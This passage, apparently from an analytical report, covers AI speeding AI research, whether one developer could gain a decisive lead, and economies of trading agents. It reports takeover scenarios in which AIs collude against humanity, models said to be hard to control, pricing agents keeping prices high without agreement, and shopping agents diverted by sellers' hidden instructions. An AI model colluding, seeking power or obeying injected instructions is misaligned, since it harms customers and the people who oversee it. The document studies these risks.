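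That 95-fold gap follows largely from Luuk's decision to make each physical test take 100 times as long. The simulation also has only one researcher, which tests one hypothesis at a time. A large population of AI systems could use a thousand laboratories to test a thousand drug candidates at once, but it would still have to wait whenever one experiment depended on the result of another. Waiting for physical tests limits AI research less, since most of its experiments run on computers, but any new chips and power stations it needs must still be built.

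### Evidence from late 2026

OpenAI has published the most detailed figures on how much of its own research is done by AI. In *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026), the company announced that it had an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks under human direction. By mid-August, its agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day worked by its human researchers. People still set nearly all the priorities, and more than half of the agents' successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention.

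The figures for October show both rapid improvement and large gaps. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), agents working alone completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models (Udinmwen, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, 2026). The median researcher used about $2,400 of AI a day at public prices, four times as much as in mid-August. Spending measures use, and the value of the agents' work may have grown more slowly.

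Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that such figures should lower expectations of an imminent explosion. A projection from benchmark scores suggested that by September the best AI could complete 26.7-hour tasks with 80% reliability. Naam puts the equivalent figure for real work at about 12 minutes inside OpenAI and nine inside Google. Even when the projection used the same models as the companies, it was 33 times too high for OpenAI and 41 times for Google.

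Agents that complete nearly half of all tasks lasting a few hours, but are reliable only for tasks lasting minutes, can save people a great deal of time. They don't replace people, because someone still has to identify the failures. In the growth model, *L* then depends on human attention as well as on *C* · *A*, and people become the bottleneck. Naam's comparison is less informative about how long that will last, because some of the real tasks may have been impossible, an objection Naam discusses, and because success on the longer ones doubled in seven months.

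Other evidence suggests that AI progress has already sped up. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examine how well 13 OpenAI models predict text from the company's own code. Their prediction error, or *loss*, has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. This measures only *pretraining*, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Either a larger training run or a better algorithm could lower the loss, so the curve alone doesn't show whether AI agents contributed to the research.

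*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a series of notes the blogger began in 2024, offers another explanation for a speed-up in broader measures of ability. Progress at the frontier roughly doubled in pace in 2024, when OpenAI introduced models that reason at length before they answer. The pace of Anthropic's models also roughly doubled, but not until late 2025. Coding agents, which many people credit for the later speed-up, were too weak to explain the earlier one. Perhaps Anthropic adopted the same kind of training about a year after OpenAI. If so, part of what looks like feedback within Anthropic is spillover from OpenAI.

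This explanation doesn't account for the change in OpenAI's loss, because training for reasoning comes after pretraining. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, also distinguishes the two stages and publishes a loss curve for Anthropic, where he is chief science officer. He writes that better algorithms have contributed most to recent gains in ability. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, less than outsiders had usually estimated. This makes a software explosion more plausible, since large gains evidently don't require ever larger training runs. But Kaplan also calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because finding better algorithms takes many experiments.

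METR's staff have seen more of Anthropic's internal evidence than any other outsiders have publicly described seeing. However, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. Researchers at both organizations were also very uncertain how to interpret the evidence. This kind of secrecy limits spillover, but it also prevents outsiders from checking how strong the feedback is.

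In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues used public data to estimate roughly how much better AI speeds up AI research. They measured ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. For AI progress to accelerate without more people or computing, each one-point gain on the index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimated about 9% per point for the period since coding agents appeared, so AI was helping to improve AI, but not enough to sustain an acceleration. This effect seemed to be getting stronger. In a note for METR (2026), two members of the team described the calibration as a very loose first draft. They found no overwhelming evidence that bottlenecks would stop an acceleration, and could not rule out a long and rapid one.

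Naam notes that the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, still projects a singularity fairly soon. Such forecasts often build on METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete on benchmarks, so the gap Naam found between benchmarks and real work weakens these forecasts.

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The steep rise in what agents can do makes that date plausible, but whether replacing researchers would lead to explosive growth still depends on *λ*, *β* and the supply of computing, and no one has measured any of these well. Evidence of feedback at one company is also weak evidence about the whole industry. If the company's discoveries spread quickly, its competitors would speed up too. Otherwise, the feedback would widen its lead.

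## Whether one system or developer could gain a decisive lead

If AI does much of the research that improves AI, a small difference in timing between two developers could become a large difference in ability. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* bases its case for a decisive strategic advantage on this possibility. The case has four premises:

1. One project starts its takeoff before the others, and they can't quickly copy what it has.
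2. AI then improves so fast that a short lead in time becomes a very large lead in ability.
3. The lead in ability gives the project power over everyone else, including rivals who try to resist.
4. The project, or the AI itself, uses that power to stop its rivals and form a singleton.

The conclusion depends on all four claims. If each had a 70% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true would be about 24%. A singleton by this route would then be unlikely, but the risk would still be too large to ignore.

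### How a head start grows

Bostrom argued that a lead of a few months, as in some of his historical cases, could be decisive even if two projects' takeoffs overlap. Suppose each project needs nine months to get from human level to crossover, where the AI does most of the work of improving itself, and three more to reach strong superintelligence. A project with a six-month lead would then reach strong superintelligence three months before its rival reaches crossover.

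The value of a lead depends on how much the leader improves in that time. *Effective compute* is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. If it grows by a factor of *G* each year, a lead of *t* years is worth

advantage = *G*<sup>*t*</sup>

If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a developer three months ahead of a rival has 1.8 times as much (10<sup>0.25</sup>). If growth becomes ten times faster, so that effective compute grows tenfold about every five weeks, the same lead gives the developer 316 times as much (10<sup>2.5</sup>).

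| Lead | Advantage at tenfold growth a year | Advantage if growth is ten times faster |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 1.2 | 6.8 |
| Three months | 1.8 | 316 |
| Six months | 3.2 | 100,000 |

The follower in this calculation goes through the same stages as the leader at the same speed, three months later. To keep the leader's advantage down to 1.8 after the speed-up, the follower would have to cut its lag to nine days.

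Spillover could shorten the lag, but perhaps not by much, because a rival that learns of a new training method still has to train a model with it, which can take months. Stealing the leader's weights could close a gap that imitation could not, because the thief only has to start running them. Bostrom compared followers to racing cyclists, who get shelter from the riders in front only if they stay close. A project that falls too far behind may no longer understand the leader's discoveries or have the equipment to use them.

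Bostrom also thought an AI project might keep its secrets better than a human organisation, since the parts of an AI need not have interests of their own and rivals can't hire them away. Every leading developer still depends on human employees, who can change jobs. In a later paper on openness in AI development, he concluded that sharing source code and scientific results could tighten the competition.

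The premise about speed depends on AI research sustaining that kind of acceleration, and nobody has yet shown that it can. The table gives little support for a decisive lead at today's pace.

### From a technical lead to power

If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a 316-fold advantage amounts to two and a half years of progress, and doesn't make an AI 316 times as intelligent. The leader would be roughly as far ahead as a company that had the AI of December 2026 while everyone else had the AI of June 2024. Such a company could prove theorems, write software and find security flaws that nobody else could, and it might become extremely rich. That would not give it control of any power stations, chip factories or armies.

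Takahashi argues that extra computing may bring less power than the raw factor suggests. To dominate other agents, an AI has to predict their actions further ahead than the time they need to react. The computing needed for many prediction problems grows exponentially with the size of the problem. If each step of a contest has ten possible continuations and a planner has to examine them all, each extra step of foresight takes ten times as much computing. A 1.8-fold advantage in computing then adds a quarter of a step, and a 316-fold advantage adds two and a half. Good planners would gain more, because they ignore most of the possibilities. Takahashi also allows that a temporary, partly lucky advantage could become permanent if the leader used it to gain new technology or resources before the others caught up.

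In a reply that Grace published with her reading guide, Christiano argued that new technologies usually spread because their inventors earn more by selling them than by hoarding them. A team with a budget of $1 billion would need to become something like 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world, which he thought conceivable but unlikely.

Larger budgets have made this threshold easier to reach. By the same calculation, a company that spends $100 billion a year needs only a hundredfold gain in productivity. A 316-fold advantage in effective compute would be more than enough if productivity rose in proportion to it. If productivity rose only with the square root of effective compute, the gain would be about 18-fold, well short of what the company needs.

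However, domination may not require outproducing everyone. In the discussion of Grace's guide, one reader pointed to Cortés and Pizarro, who each conquered an American empire with a few hundred men. Others objected that these conquests depended heavily on European diseases and large numbers of local allies. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the writing of *AI 2027*, replied that an AI could find allies too, perhaps by advising one side in a war between humans. Allies would make a takeover by a small group more plausible, but they would know about Cortés and could change sides.

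A leading developer also relies on suppliers and customers. It buys chips from companies that depend on a single Dutch firm, ASML, for the machines that print the most advanced designs. Its data centres need electricity and stand on some government's territory. Christiano thought a government was more likely to confiscate a dominant firm's assets than to let that firm seize the world's resources. If the developer sells its AI widely, customers also gain some of the power. Grace notes that the instances of one model could together be more capable than all of humanity without having any strategic advantage, because different people would control them.

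These objections are much weaker if the leader is a state. Bostrom expected powerful governments to nationalise any project they thought was close to takeoff. A government already has an army and can compel suppliers within its borders, so it would need a smaller technical lead. The 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* urges the United States to win the race. One of its essays, *The Free World Must Prevail*, predicts that superintelligence will give its owner a decisive military advantage, comparable perhaps only to nuclear weapons.

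Rivals can combine against a leader, but Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argues from historical cases that even gradual, widely shared growth could produce a winner. He disputes the common view that several projects will always be only slightly less powerful than the best one, and that coalitions will balance it. The lead-time calculation supports him on one point, since a project slightly behind in time can be far behind in ability. Two rivals that pool their resources outweigh a leader with 1.8 times the ability of each, but it would take more than 300 rivals to outweigh a leader with 316 times the ability of each.

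Wu observes in a student dissertation that rivals don't need to match the leader, because blocking an attempt at domination usually takes less power than succeeding at one. This is often true, but it depends on the weapons involved and on whether the rivals notice the attempt in time and agree to act. Together, the second to tenth most powerful countries could probably overpower the strongest one, but they rarely unite to do so.

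### Would the leader use its advantage?

Between 1945 and 1949, the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons. Some prominent thinkers, including Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann, advocated threatening or launching a first strike on the Soviet Union. The American government instead proposed the Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have put nuclear technology under an international agency. Stalin rejected it, and the monopoly ended without either the United States or an international body gaining control of the world. The case is better evidence that the United States showed restraint than that it passed up world domination, because it isn't clear that its few bombs would have been enough to achieve it.

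Bostrom doubted that an AI would show the same restraint. Governments usually value what they already have more than what they might gain. None would stake all its territory on a one-in-ten chance of expanding tenfold, but an AI that valued every square kilometre equally would have no reason to refuse the bet. People also follow moral rules and fear acts that they can't undo. Wu replies that ruling the world might not be the best way for an AI with several objectives to satisfy them. Either could be right, because the answer depends on the goals the AI acquires in training, which developers can't yet reliably inspect.

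A cautious leader may also give up its lead. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026, Axios) draws on interviews with more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. Anthropic told Axios that it "may slow down or hold back even when it costs us" and pointed to a delay in training a recent model. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. A developer that is three months ahead and stops work for three months loses its whole lead unless its rivals stop too. Slower releases reduce the lead much less, since the research can continue in private.

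The developer's caution also matters only if the developer can control the AI, because a company that doesn't want to rule the world could still build a system that tries to. Mills's sources said that the strongest internal models had proved difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in tests.

### How far apart developers were in late 2026

Public rankings for late 2026 show several developers close together. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first in mid-November and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second, with 62 points. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 60, up from 50 for Google's highest-ranked model three weeks earlier.

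Which model ranks first depends on the test. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) puts GPT-6.2 Astra first on tasks from fields such as chip design, finance and biology. Lee compared two earlier models in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. OpenAI's model led Anthropic's by 166 to 164 on a combined index but trailed it by 164 to 167 on software engineering.

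Developers of *open-weight* models publish the weights, so anyone with enough computers can run them. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long ago a publicly available closed model first reached the best open model's score. On 3 December, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and the best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. At tenfold growth a year, these gaps correspond to factors of about 1.8 and 3.1. Epoch AI puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months.

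These figures depend on which tests are used. When Artificial Analysis (2026) revised its index in October, the gap between the best closed model and the best open-weight one grew from 3 points to 12. The new version relies mainly on tests that are private or have hidden answers, so exposure to public tests may have raised some open-weight models' earlier scores. It also includes more scientific research, where those models did especially poorly.

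Even a perfect test of public models would leave out unreleased ones, which matter most for a decisive lead. Mills's sources said that Anthropic and OpenAI both had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Raschka notes that developers may have reached the scores in his comparison earlier with private models. If a leader uses each model internally for four months before releasing it, and a follower releases its models at once, the real gap is seven months when the public gap is three.

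The leader can spend those months using the private model for research, while rivals have no product to study. According to Mills, people at both companies were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use. A developer that did so might gradually fall in the public rankings while its real lead grew.

Rankings also compare one running model with another, so two developers with equally good models would get the same score even if one had enough computers to run ten times as many instances. That difference would matter a great deal in research, business or war.

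Anthropic and OpenAI both keep stronger models private, so the real gap between them could be smaller or larger than the public one. The evidence therefore doesn't establish that either company is far ahead of its closest rival. There is better evidence that both have a hidden lead over everyone who depends on public or open-weight models.

### Would a world of several powers last?

If no project gains a decisive lead during takeoff, one could still do so later, or the remaining projects could merge. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that the world would eventually become a singleton. He cited the growth of political units from hunter-gatherer bands to nation states and international bodies, and technologies such as surveillance and lie detection that could help a single authority keep control. A catastrophe might also increase support for a singleton, but two world wars led only to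 the League of Nations and the United Nations, neither of which came close to becoming one. Bostrom also noted that cryptography could make centralised control harder.

The change to a singleton may also be irreversible. A singleton with good enough surveillance might never face a serious challenge, whereas a multipolar world can end at any time. If a multipolar world had a constant 5% chance of ending each decade, it would have even odds of lasting about 135 years and less than a 1% chance of lasting a thousand. If instead the powers learned to live together and the risk halved every decade, they would have about a 90% chance of coexisting indefinitely.

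Rivals might prefer a merger to a war. Suppose two AI systems compete for resources worth 100. One has a 60% chance of winning a war, and the fighting would destroy a fifth of the resources. On average, war would leave the stronger system with 48 and the weaker one with 32. Any peaceful division that gives the stronger system between 48 and 68 is therefore better for both.

A deal between AI systems is hard to keep because a system that grows faster will later be able to demand more. The systems might solve this by jointly building a successor that pursues an agreed mixture of their goals, provided that each can check the other's work. In one of the two endings of *AI 2027*, the leading American and Chinese AIs build such a successor, and people are left out of the deal because they no longer have any bargaining power. The successor then governs the world and eventually kills everyone.

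Wu's worst case is also a coalition of sorts, in which several AIs rule the world, use people as slaves and eventually stop needing them. Wu still considers this safer than rule by one AI. If one system tried to exterminate humanity, another might prevent it because it didn't want its rival to benefit. This protection would depend on the AIs remaining rivals, so a bargain between them would remove it. There may also be less rivalry than expected from the number of owners if many of them build their agents on the same open-weight model.

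### Deterrence by sabotage

Governments might keep the world multipolar by force. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that if one state made a bid for AI dominance, its rivals would sabotage the project. They could begin with spying and covert cyberattacks on training runs, go on to attack power supplies or cooling systems, and bomb the data centres as a last resort. Because every state expects this, none has much to gain from racing ahead. Hendrycks and colleagues call this *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, by analogy with mutual assured destruction, the doctrine that nuclear powers don't attack each other because both would be destroyed. They want states to make the threat more stable by agreeing on the steps of escalation, building data centres far from cities and allowing inspections.

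Critics have questioned the analogy with nuclear deterrence, which threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas sabotage has to come before the rival succeeds. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND warned in 2025 that such a doctrine could encourage preventive attacks and make a crisis more dangerous. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), doubted that states could observe each other's progress well enough or rely on sabotage to stop it. An AI project might cross the critical threshold through a better algorithm, which would be much harder to detect from outside than a missile launch.

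Faster growth would make the timing even harder. If effective compute grew tenfold every five weeks, a state that took three months to detect a rival's takeoff and agree on a response would face a system with 316 times its initial effective compute. An attack that set the rival back a month would reduce that by only a factor of 6.8. Destroying a data centre would reduce the number of instances the rival can run, but it wouldn't destroy copies of the weights stored elsewhere.

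Sabotage is most promising against a project that needs a few enormous, visible data centres. It would work much less well against a state whose AI runs on thousands of smaller sites that also serve hospitals, banks and factories, because an attacker would have to damage much of the civilian economy to stop the AI.

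## Economies in which AI agents trade and work with one another

If no developer gains a decisive lead, agents that work for different owners will need ways to deal with one another. People with different goals often trade, and companies are already building markets in which agents can trade on their owners' behalf. Each agent's behaviour in such a market affects the prices and offers others face, so a habit that would hardly matter in an agent acting alone can change the outcome for everyone.

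### How agents buy and sell

Suppose a traveller asks an AI agent to book a hotel room. The agent first finds sellers, usually by searching a catalogue where hotels' agents have registered. It then negotiates. It can ask dozens of hotels about details the catalogue leaves out, which would take a person hours on the phone, and each hotel's agent can reply with an offer.

Buyers' agents can also bargain with each other. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes two agents that want the same accommodation on the same date. The agent whose user cares less can let the other have it in return for a payment, then spend the money on something its user wants more.

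The agent can then pay through x402, a widely used protocol. It requests something that costs money, such as data, and the website returns a price. The agent signs an authorisation to transfer digital dollars, and an intermediary records the transfer on a blockchain, a public ledger kept by many computers.

Agents need a way to judge whether to trust strangers. Tomašev and colleagues suggest digitally signed credentials. For example, a marketplace could certify that a seller has completed 500 sales, and a buyer's agent could check the signature. This helps only if the buyer trusts the marketplace. A reputation deters cheating only if the cheat would lose more by damaging it than they would gain by cheating, so it fails if they can easily start again under a new name.

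The public systems in use so far do badly at showing which agents can be trusted. ERC-8004, a set of blockchain registries for agents' identities and reputations, received more than 170,000 registrations between January and May 2026. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that only 3% to 15% of the agents, depending on the blockchain, had a valid registration file and a working service. Between 59% and 91% of the reviewers showed signs of being coordinated fake accounts. The median cost of faking or ruining a reputation was 5.5 cents on one blockchain and less than half a cent on the other two.

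Payment counts are just as misleading. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) counted 136.7 million x402 payments on the blockchain Base over 280 days to June 2026, worth $44.1 million, or about 32 cents each. About 21% of the payments were fictitious, such as those from a wallet to itself, and a further 64% stayed within groups of linked wallets. At most $20.3 million could have been genuine, and only $187,861 could be traced to an identifiable service. Generating the same number of payments would have cost about $356,000 in transaction fees. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) used a narrower count and found 11.64 million payments on Base, worth $639,049.

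### Planned or accidental, sealed or open

Tomašev and colleagues call a set of linked markets for agents a *sandbox economy* and classify these economies in two ways. An economy is *intentional* if people designed it for a purpose, but it can also emerge by accident as agents spread. It is *permeable* if money, goods and crises can pass between it and the human economy, and *impermeable* if they can't.

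Tomašev and colleagues expect that, by default, an economy of AI agents will arise by accident and be open, with agents joining the existing economy. A simulation with invented customers, by contrast, is intentional and sealed. No single company can prevent an open economy, because keeping its own agents apart does not stop everyone else's from trading. A completely sealed economy would also be useless, since nothing of value could leave it. Tomašev and colleagues therefore consider partial barriers, such as a separate currency for agents with controls on its exchange for ordinary money. Their work on patchwork AGI adds human checks before agents' actions affect real systems.

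A separate currency could also make trade fairer. Every user would receive the same amount, and their agents would bid for shared resources such as computing time. The result would pass the philosopher Ronald Dworkin's "envy test" if no user preferred someone else's purchases and leftover currency to their own. But Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that equal budgets don't make agents equally good at bidding.

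### A simulated market

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) describe a sealed market that they built, mostly at Microsoft. In its larger version, 100 customers' agents bought from the agents of 300 invented restaurants or building contractors. Each customer wanted up to three items and one or two extras, such as live music. The customer's agent didn't know at first which businesses offered them or at what price. It had to search, send messages, compare offers and pay. Its score for a purchase was

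gain = value × fit − price

Fit is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 if it doesn't. The value is twice the usual price of the items. If a customer wants live music and a dish that usually costs $11, they gain $12 by paying $10 at a restaurant that offers both, but lose $10 if the restaurant has no music.

With an ordinary text search, agents running on leading commercial models did better than a rule that chose the cheapest restaurant with the right menu and ignored the extras. When given the three best matches, agents running on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total gain.

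Customers gained less when the search returned more businesses. With 100 businesses instead of three, their total gain fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting, and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they found. They also tended to accept the first offer. Depending on the model and the type of business, agents chose the first of three offers 60% to 100% of the time and rarely chose the third. Bansal and colleagues estimate that replying first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage.

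Favoring the first offer would be a minor flaw in one shopper's agent, but if most shoppers' agents do it, a restaurant gains more by replying faster than by improving its food or cutting its prices. A marketplace could remove much of this advantage by holding all offers until a deadline. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and the agents could not learn from earlier purchases. The problem is still important enough that *PriceBench* (2026), a test of booking agents, checks for it before measuring what a model prefers.

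Some agents were also easy to deceive. Sellers tried to mislead buyers' agents with fake awards, invented reviews and hidden instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these, but hidden instructions often diverted every payment from agents running on GPT-4o and two small open models. In an open economy, real people would lose that money to fraud.

### Bargaining with a better or worse agent

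Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) let agents trade real belongings. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each employee's agent received $100 to spend. The agents then bargained for a week without consulting anyone. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The employees then exchanged the goods, which ranged from a snowboard to a bag of 19 ping-pong balls.

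Anthropic also ran three versions of the market in which nobody carried out the deals. In two of these, each person had a 50% chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, instead of the more capable Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The average price was about $20, so these differences were roughly 12% to 13%. Opus sold one broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38.

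People barely noticed the difference. They rated the fairness of deals at 4.05 out of 7 with Opus and 4.06 with Haiku, where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had each model once in the mixed markets, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 with Haiku. If people had chosen at random, at least 17 would have preferred Opus about 17% of the time. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on prices after Anthropic adjusted for the higher asking prices of sellers who gave that instruction.

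A few dollars matter little in an office market, but an agent that made 1,000 such deals a year would cost its owner about $2,500 if the gap stayed the same. Tomašev and colleagues worry about this repetition because agents can negotiate far more often than people. They cite an earlier study of bargaining between agents, *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), in which more capable assistants also got better deals for their users.

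The advantage isn't universal. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) simulated supply-chain bargaining and found that greater ability led to more balanced deals, and that a more capable buyer's agent did not necessarily get more for the buyer. Both findings could be right, since supply-chain bargaining differs from haggling over used goods, but they make it unsafe to assume that the owner of the best model always gets the better deal.

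### Keeping prices high without an agreement

Agents can also serve their owners well at everyone else's expense. Companies that agree to keep prices high break the law in most countries, but software may set prices just as high without any agreement.

*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) uses an example market to show why high prices can last. Four sellers each have a cost of 1 per item. At the competitive price of 1.33, no seller could gain by changing its own price alone, and each earns about 0.08 a round. If all four charge 2.05, as a monopolist would, each earns 0.20. A seller that cuts its price to 1.50 while the others stay at 2.05 earns 0.34. If the others respond by dropping to the competitive price and it follows, it gains 0.14 once and then loses 0.12 in every later round. After two rounds of this punishment, it is worse off than if it had kept its price at 2.05. The ten loyal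 agents harmed their owners because nothing discouraged them from acting. Sellers that meet repeatedly can avoid such harm by punishing price cuts, but their customers then pay higher prices.

In 2020, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, showed that simple programs can learn to do this by trial and error. They used *Q-learning*, in which a program estimates the long-run profit from each price in each situation. After every round, it updates one estimate:

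new estimate = (1 − *α*) × old estimate + *α* × (profit + *δ* × best estimate for the next situation)

Here *α* sets how quickly the program learns, and *δ* sets how much future profit counts. The programs could not communicate, and nobody told them to cooperate. They usually settled somewhat below the monopoly price but well above the competitive one. If one cut its price, the other punished it for a while, and then both gradually returned to the higher price. Learning this behavior took hundreds of thousands of rounds, so it was doubtful that real companies would see the same result.

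Language models don't need this long training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) told agents in ordinary language to maximise long-term profit, and prices quickly rose above the competitive level. Seemingly harmless changes to the wording of the instructions affected how far prices rose. To test one possible cause, the researchers replaced some agents' notes with ones that warned against price wars, and those agents then charged substantially more. In an August 2026 version of the paper, they report that the main result also holds with GPT-5.2.

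Later experiments tested whether prices stay high when the sellers differ. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) used DeepSeek-R1 and varied how far ahead the agents planned, what they knew and how many there were.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less market data | 7% |
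| One larger and one smaller model | 21% |
| One language model and one Q-learning program | 2% to 8% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Lee's results are less reassuring than this evidence, which suggests that a varied market with many sellers would be fairly safe. Lee put the cheapest models from four developers into the four-seller market, testing 11 combinations with 20 runs each. When all the sellers ran on Claude, they captured 79% of the extra profit that a monopoly would bring, compared with 72% for Gemini and 24% for DeepSeek. Sellers running on GPT captured none of it, but only because their prices drifted so high that customers stopped buying.

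Mixing models did not reliably lower prices. Markets that included Gemini, which started with the highest prices, became more collusive than expected from the single-model results, while markets that included Claude became less collusive than expected. Gemini earned less than Claude or DeepSeek in the mixed markets because they charged slightly less and took its customers. A regulator that looked for the most profitable company could therefore miss the one that had raised the price.

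The way a company sets up its agent can also affect prices. In experiments reported in *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026), agents that saw their own and their rivals' recent prices and set a new price each round could keep prices high. Other agents saw only summaries and chose a range of prices for 25 rounds at a time. When these agents competed with one another, prices moved towards the competitive level.

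These are all laboratory markets in which agents sell simple products to simulated customers. The best evidence from a real market comes from a study by Assad and colleagues, which Lee cites, of older pricing software at German petrol stations. Where two stations competed locally, profit margins rose after both had adopted the software, but not when only one had. This suggests that margins rose because the programs interacted rather than because each one set prices better.

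### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Automated traders have already caused trouble by reacting quickly to one another. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of large American companies fell to almost 1,000 points, or about 9%, below the previous day's close. More than half of the fall took place within minutes, and prices soon recovered much of the loss.

The two US market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, traced the sequence in a joint report that September. An investment firm had started a program to sell 75,000 US stock market futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and resold them to one another. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts, but their combined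 holdings grew by only about 200.

The program treated this activity as a sign of a busy market. If trading rises from 10,000 to 30,000 contracts a minute, a program set to sell 9% of the volume sells 2,700 a minute instead of 900, even if no new buyers have arrived. The fall stopped after the futures exchange automatically paused trading for five seconds, which gave buyers time to return. By then the disruption had spread to individual shares, some of which sold for a cent. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

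Kirilenko and colleagues (2017) found that the most active high-frequency traders did not change their pattern of trading as prices fell in the Flash Crash of May 6, 2010. Programs can therefore make a crash worse without any of them malfunctioning. But interaction between programs wasn't the only cause. Investors were already nervous about Greek debt, people had chosen the rule that a large automated selling program followed, and a London trader later pleaded guilty to placing fake orders that day.

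The trading programs in the 2010 crash followed fixed rules. An agent that can reason might recognise that a share in a healthy company is worth more than a cent, but it might equally conclude that everyone else was about to sell. The futures contracts in that crash also traded on one exchange, which could halt trading for everyone at once. *Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom* describes a fictional crisis in 2028 that spreads much further. Agents respond to an internet outage by moving work to other cloud companies, whose own agents mistake the traffic for an attack. The trouble spreads to power grids, driverless cars and stock markets, and some order returns only after all markets are temporarily shut down and engineers make a huge effort. The scenario depends on a long chain of agents all reacting badly, but the 2010 crash makes the first few steps believable.

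### Hanson's economy of copied minds

Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) is the fullest attempt to describe an economy of many artificial minds. An *em* is a computer emulation of a particular person's brain, made from a detailed scan. Hanson assumes that ems arrive before any other human-level AI, that they can do almost any job and are cheap to copy, and that competition is strong and regulation weak. He then uses standard economics to work out what would follow.

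The central result is that wages fall almost to the cost of running an em. Suppose an em costs $1 an hour to run and its work earns $30. Running another copy is profitable until so many copies compete for work that each earns little more than $1 an hour. Total output grows rapidly because factories can produce workers as fast as they produce machines. Hanson expects the economy to double about once a month. A typical em thinks about 1,000 times as fast as a person, so it experiences more than 80 years during each doubling.

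Most ems descend from fewer than a thousand unusually productive people, and copies of the same person form clans that trust one another. Many copies exist for only a few hours to finish one task. Biological humans can no longer earn a living by working, so people who own nothing depend on charity or the state, while owners of shares or land become rich.

Hanson's assumption about timing has proved least accurate. Language models now do much of the work he expected ems to do, and nobody has emulated a human brain. His predictions about clans, retirement and city life depend on minds with human needs, so they are of little use for understanding today's agents. His wage argument applies to any worker that owners can copy cheaply, whether or not it is a brain emulation.

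Hanson's scenario depends on competition. If a few companies own all the best models, or if their pricing agents learn to avoid price wars, the price of AI labour could stay well above its running cost, and the owners would keep the difference. Governments might also limit or tax copying. The scenario also requires ems (brain emulations), or their owners, to keep respecting the property of people who contribute nothing to production and may have lost much of their political influence. Human wages could hold up longer than Hanson expects wherever people still do something that AI can't, because cheaper AI would make that work more valuable.

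### Looking for agents in data on jobs, productivity and pay

No real economy resembles Hanson's, which doubles every month. The American economy grows by a few percent a year. Weaker versions of the effects he describes could still appear in figures for jobs, productivity and pay, but they would be hard to trace to AI. For example, workers' share of American income has been declining since about 2000, long before companies had AI agents, so economists could not attribute a further fall to AI without other evidence.

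Pricing offers a more direct clue. A 2026 study by Adams and co-authors, cited by Fish and colleagues, found that the share of pricing jobs that involve AI has risen more than tenfold since 2010. Markups, the gap between price and cost, also grew faster at companies that adopted AI pricing. The programs could cause this by avoiding price wars, or simply by better estimating what customers will pay.

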